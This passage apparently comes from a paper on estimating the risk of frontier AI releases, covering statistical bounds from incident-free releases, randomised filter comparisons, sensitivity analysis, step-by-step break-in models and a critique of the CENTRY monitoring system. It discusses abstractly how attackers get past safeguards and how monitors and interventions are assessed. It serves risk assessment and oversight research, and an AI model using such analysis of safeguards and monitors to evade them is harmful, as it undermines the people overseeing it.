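Suppose 20 comparable, independent releases have gone by without an incident. If each had a risk p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)²⁰. Setting that to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 13.9%

Twenty releases without an incident are compatible with a risk of up to about one in seven per release, at 95% confidence. If the true risk were 5%, there would be a 36% chance of seeing no incidents in 20 releases. Developers would need 299 incident-free releases to bring the upper bound below 1%, which would take about 15 years at 20 releases a year.

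Even 13.9% is too low if the releases were not really comparable or independent:

| Assumption about the 20 quiet releases | Upper bound on the next release's risk |
|---|---|
| Comparable and independent | 13.9% |
| Only half of all incidents would have come to light | 27.8% |
| The expected number of incidents grows by 20% with each release | 45.9% |
| Four groups of five, each sharing one safeguard that either holds or fails for the whole group | 52.7% |
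| Only the last three systems had the dangerous ability | 63.2% |

Unreported incidents are a concern. Ziosi and colleagues note that the main public incident databases rely on voluntary reporting, and Banerjee and Raju note that these databases cover the United States much better than many countries in the Global South.

The bound for shared safeguards treats each group of five releases as one trial, so the 20 releases count as four trials and the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/4). If all 20 releases shared one safeguard, they would count as a single trial, and the upper bound would be 95%. Real safeguards rarely fail for every system at once, so the correct bound lies between these extremes.

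If twenty releases pass without an incident, the expected number of incidents across all of them was at most about 3.0. If the expected number per release grew by a fifth each time as capability increased, the next release could have up to 0.62 expected incidents, or a 46% chance of at least one. Earlier releases provide less evidence about the next one because their systems were weaker, and they provide none if those systems could not have caused the harm.

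### Smaller units and randomised safeguards

A developer can study individual sessions instead of treating each release as a single case. A hosted system can have millions of sessions a day, and most decisions about filters, limits and customer access concern harms that appear at that scale. If a system gives dangerous medical advice in one session in 10,000, a sample of 10 million sessions will contain about 1,000 examples, enough to measure the rate to within about 6%. The developer doesn't need a theory of frontier risk to decide which of two filters reduces this harm more.

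Like staged releases, this approach is much weaker for rare incidents. Even if sessions were independent, a developer with 100 million sessions a month would need about 5.8 billion sessions without a serious break-in, or nearly five years of use, to show that the monthly risk of one is below 5%.

A developer can also randomise safeguards, as it would randomise versions in a staged release. Suppose it randomly assigns two filters, both of which meet its standards, to a million accounts each. Misuse succeeds in 200 accounts with the old filter and 120 with the new one. The rate of successful misuse with the new filter is 0.6 times the rate with the old one, with a 95% interval of 0.48 to 0.75.

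The developer can combine this result with a separate estimate of the system's overall risk. If the risk with the old filter is 5%, the new filter would reduce it to 3%. Lin and colleagues describe a breast cancer model by Candido dos Reis and colleagues (2017) that similarly adds treatment effects from trials to a prediction model. Another method in their review, by Silva (2016), analyses a small experiment together with a large observational record. An AI developer with extensive logs but few safe opportunities to experiment could use the same idea.

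Both methods assume that the measured effect carries over to the cases of interest. Lin and colleagues warn that in medicine, a treatment may work less well in routine care than in a trial, and that models sometimes assume its benefits last longer than any trial has tested. With AI, a filter that stops ordinary fraud may not stop a skilled attacker, and attackers may learn to get around it.

Randomisation is also ethical only when the worst plausible harm under each option is tolerable, as it may be with two adequate filters.

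### Sensitivity analysis

When developers cannot randomise, they can ask how badly exchangeability would have to fail to change a decision. In the invented record of 200 systems, 30% of the 20 high scorers that developers released openly had an incident, as did 5% of the 80 they restricted. Let k be the risk the restricted systems would have had under open release, divided by the risk of those actually released. The risk of open release for high scorers as a group is then:

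0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × k × 30% = 6% + 24% × k

| k | Risk for high scorers under open release |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18% |
| 1 (exchangeability) | 30% |
| 1.5 | 42% |
| 2 | 54% |

A developer with a limit of 35% would stay within it only if k is below about 1.2. Developers tend to restrict the systems that worry them most, so k could easily be higher, which makes the 30% estimate a poor basis for approval.

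The same record is much stronger evidence that restriction helped. Restriction would have made no difference to the 80 systems only if their risk under open release had also been 5%, which requires k to be one-sixth. Developers seem unlikely to have restricted systems that were so much safer than the ones they released.

Sensitivity analysis assumes less than exchangeability but more than the no-assumption approach, which gave a range of 6% to 86%. Its weakness is that someone has to judge which values of k are plausible. Comparing laboratory tests of the released and restricted systems can inform that judgment, but not if the reasons for restricting systems never showed up in tests.

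### Modelling the steps to an incident

Engineers estimate the risk of nuclear accidents without waiting for many to happen. They use fault trees to trace an accident back to its possible causes, and event trees to follow an initial failure to its possible outcomes. Ziosi and colleagues describe similar work on AI, including a method by Murray and colleagues that divides a scenario into a sequence of events and estimates the probability of each. Researchers have applied this method to nine kinds of cyber risk.

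Suppose a break-in through a newly released system requires four steps:

1. A capable criminal group tries to use the system (50%).
2. The group gets past the safeguards (20%).
3. The system finds a usable flaw in the target's software (30%).
4. The target fails to stop the attack (40%).

If each percentage is the probability of that step given the earlier ones, the risk is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 1.2%.

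The method needs no record of similar releases because a developer can study some of the steps before any release. The developer can hire testers to attack the safeguards and run the system on copies of real software. It can also account for an action at the step that the action affects. For example, a safeguard that halves the probability of step 2 reduces the total to 0.6%, as long as it doesn't change the other steps.

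But errors in the estimates multiply, so if each estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the risk could be anywhere from 0.075% to 19.2%. Tests may also understate how likely a step is because, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, evaluators often give a model less computing power, fewer attempts or worse tools than its users will have. The calculation also leaves out any route to an incident that nobody has thought of. It is more reliable for deciding which safeguard reduces a known danger most than for showing that the total risk is very low.

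### Forecasts conditional on a release

When data are lacking, a developer can ask experts for forecasts. Experts can combine evidence that no single record contains, such as test results, knowledge of criminal groups and experience with earlier systems. They can also forecast the effects of a kind of release that has never happened. Ziosi and colleagues accept that such forecasts may be necessary for rare, severe risks, but note that researchers have not yet explored their proper use and limits for frontier AI.

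The wording of the question can change the forecast. Suppose a developer asks outside experts, "If we deploy this system, how likely is an incident?" The experts know that the developer will run private tests first and deploy the system only if it passes. Of 1,000 such systems, 200 are faulty, and 50 of these pass the tests. Of the 800 sound systems, 760 pass. A faulty system has a 30% chance of causing an incident if deployed. If the developer holds it back, staff still use it, and the chance of an incident is 5%.

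| Action | Forecast conditional on the developer's choice | Risk if the action is taken whatever the tests find |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy | 1.9% | 6% |
| Hold back | 3.9% | 1% |

The conditional forecasts make deployment look safer than holding the system back. Of the 810 systems that the developer deploys, 50 (6%) are faulty, compared with 150 of the 190 that it holds back (79%). The experts have correctly inferred that a decision to deploy is evidence of good test results, but the decision doesn't make the system any safer. If the developer reads the forecasts, skips the tests and deploys, the risk is 20%, because 200 of the 1,000 systems are faulty.

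In symbols, the experts have estimated P(Y = 1 | A = deploy), while the developer needs P(Y(deploy) = 1). The two are equal if the experts know everything relevant that will influence the decision, which is exchangeability again. The developer can therefore run its tests and show the experts the results before they forecast. It can also ask them to suppose that a coin toss will decide whether to deploy, although people may find that hard to imagine consistently.

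A forecast of harm conditional on deployment can also overstate the harm that deployment would cause. If developers deploy early mainly when a rival has just released a dangerous system, a decision to deploy is evidence that the risk of harm was already higher.

Scoring the experts is difficult in either case. If the developer doesn't deploy the system, nobody finds out whether the forecast for deployment was right.

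### What CENTRY estimates

Banerjee and Raju's CENTRY could appear to avoid the shortage of releases, because it learns from the continuing interactions of one deployed system. It gives separate risk ratings to the system's data, hardware and model, and updates them after every interaction. It derives the ratings from:

q(zₜ | y₁, …, yₜ, c₁, …, cₜ₋₁)

Here zₜ is the system's hidden state at time t, including the state of each risk; y₁ to yₜ are the interactions so far; and c₁ to cₜ₋₁ are the past interventions, such as disabling a data source. The formula contains no present or future action, so the ratings describe current conditions, not risks under a stated strategy.

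CENTRY also simulates what would follow each possible intervention before choosing one, and estimates the probability that each risk will exceed its permitted level over a chosen number of steps. These estimates have the form of forecasts under a strategy, but they concern whether a risk gets too high, not whether an incident occurs. The estimates are correct only if CENTRY has learned what its interventions cause rather than what usually follows them.

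CENTRY chooses its interventions using only recorded information, which helps because hidden reasons cannot influence the choice. Banerjee and Raju prove that it never uses information from the future. They call this property "causal", but it doesn't show that CENTRY's estimates of an intervention's effect are right. A fixed rule that always intervenes when a rating is high violates positivity, because CENTRY never observes what would have happened at that rating without intervention.

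Banerjee and Raju's worked example is about an assistant that gives clinicians information about medication. After the assistant gives an unusually confident answer without a source, the data risk is rated 0.977, above the limit of 0.3. CENTRY disables an unreliable source and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant can give a confident answer. It predicts that the rating will then fall to 0.02. Banerjee and Raju chose these figures for illustration. They don't predict what the rating would be if the sources were left unchanged, so the example can't show how much of the fall the intervention would cause.

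They recognise that the effect of interventions needs separate evidence. One of their theorems guarantees an expected fall in total risk only if interventions work often enough. For instance, if a successful intervention lowers the risk by at least 2 points, and the risk can otherwise rise by up to 3, interventions must work more than 60% of the time. Their actual success rate has to be estimated from controlled trials or similar evidence. CENTRY hasn't been validated experimentally, and it doesn't explicitly model interactions between AI systems. It may eventually help a developer decide when to restrict a system already in use, but it doesn't estimate the risk of releasing a new one.

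### From routine updates to a first dangerous release

The assumptions are most credible when a developer makes the same well-defined choice many times and can randomise it. They become less credible as the options get vaguer, the number of cases falls and the effects on other developers grow.

| Decision | How credible are the assumptions? | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Routine update to a hosted system | High for common harms that stay with the user | Random assignment in a staged release |
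| Choice between two adequate safeguards | High for common misuse, lower for skilled attackers | Randomised comparison, then deliberate attacks |
| Suspending a suspicious account | Moderate if staff record their reasons and don't suspend every such account | Detailed logs and sensitivity analysis |
| Redeploying after major retraining | Low to moderate, depending on how much has changed | Reruns of old cases and a small release |
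| Publishing weights similar to those already public | Low, because releases are few and affect one another | Bounds, models of specific attacks and monitoring of earlier releases |
| First release of a dangerous capability | Very low, because no comparable case exists | Models of specific attacks, expert forecasts and tests of safeguards |

Better records could move some decisions up this scale. Developers could record the exact version, its safeguards and the number of sessions, and write down the reasons for a decision before they know its outcome. OpenAI's dissent reports on training runs could serve this purpose if the company kept them in a consistent format. Records should also include systems that developers held back, with their test results, so that forecasters can compare them with released systems.

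No single company has all the missing information. Ziosi and colleagues describe three kinds of post-release data: where people use models, how they use them, and what harm results. Companies collect and disclose these data inconsistently. If incident reporting were mandatory, a lack of reported incidents would be better evidence that a release had caused little harm. Sharing release dates across companies would help forecasters study interference.

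Pooling records would only partly solve the shortage of cases. If five developers each contributed 20 comparable, independent releases without an incident, the upper bound on the risk per release would fall from 13.9% to 3.0%. That is still far too high for a risk of catastrophe, and the bound would be weaker if all five relied on similar safeguards.
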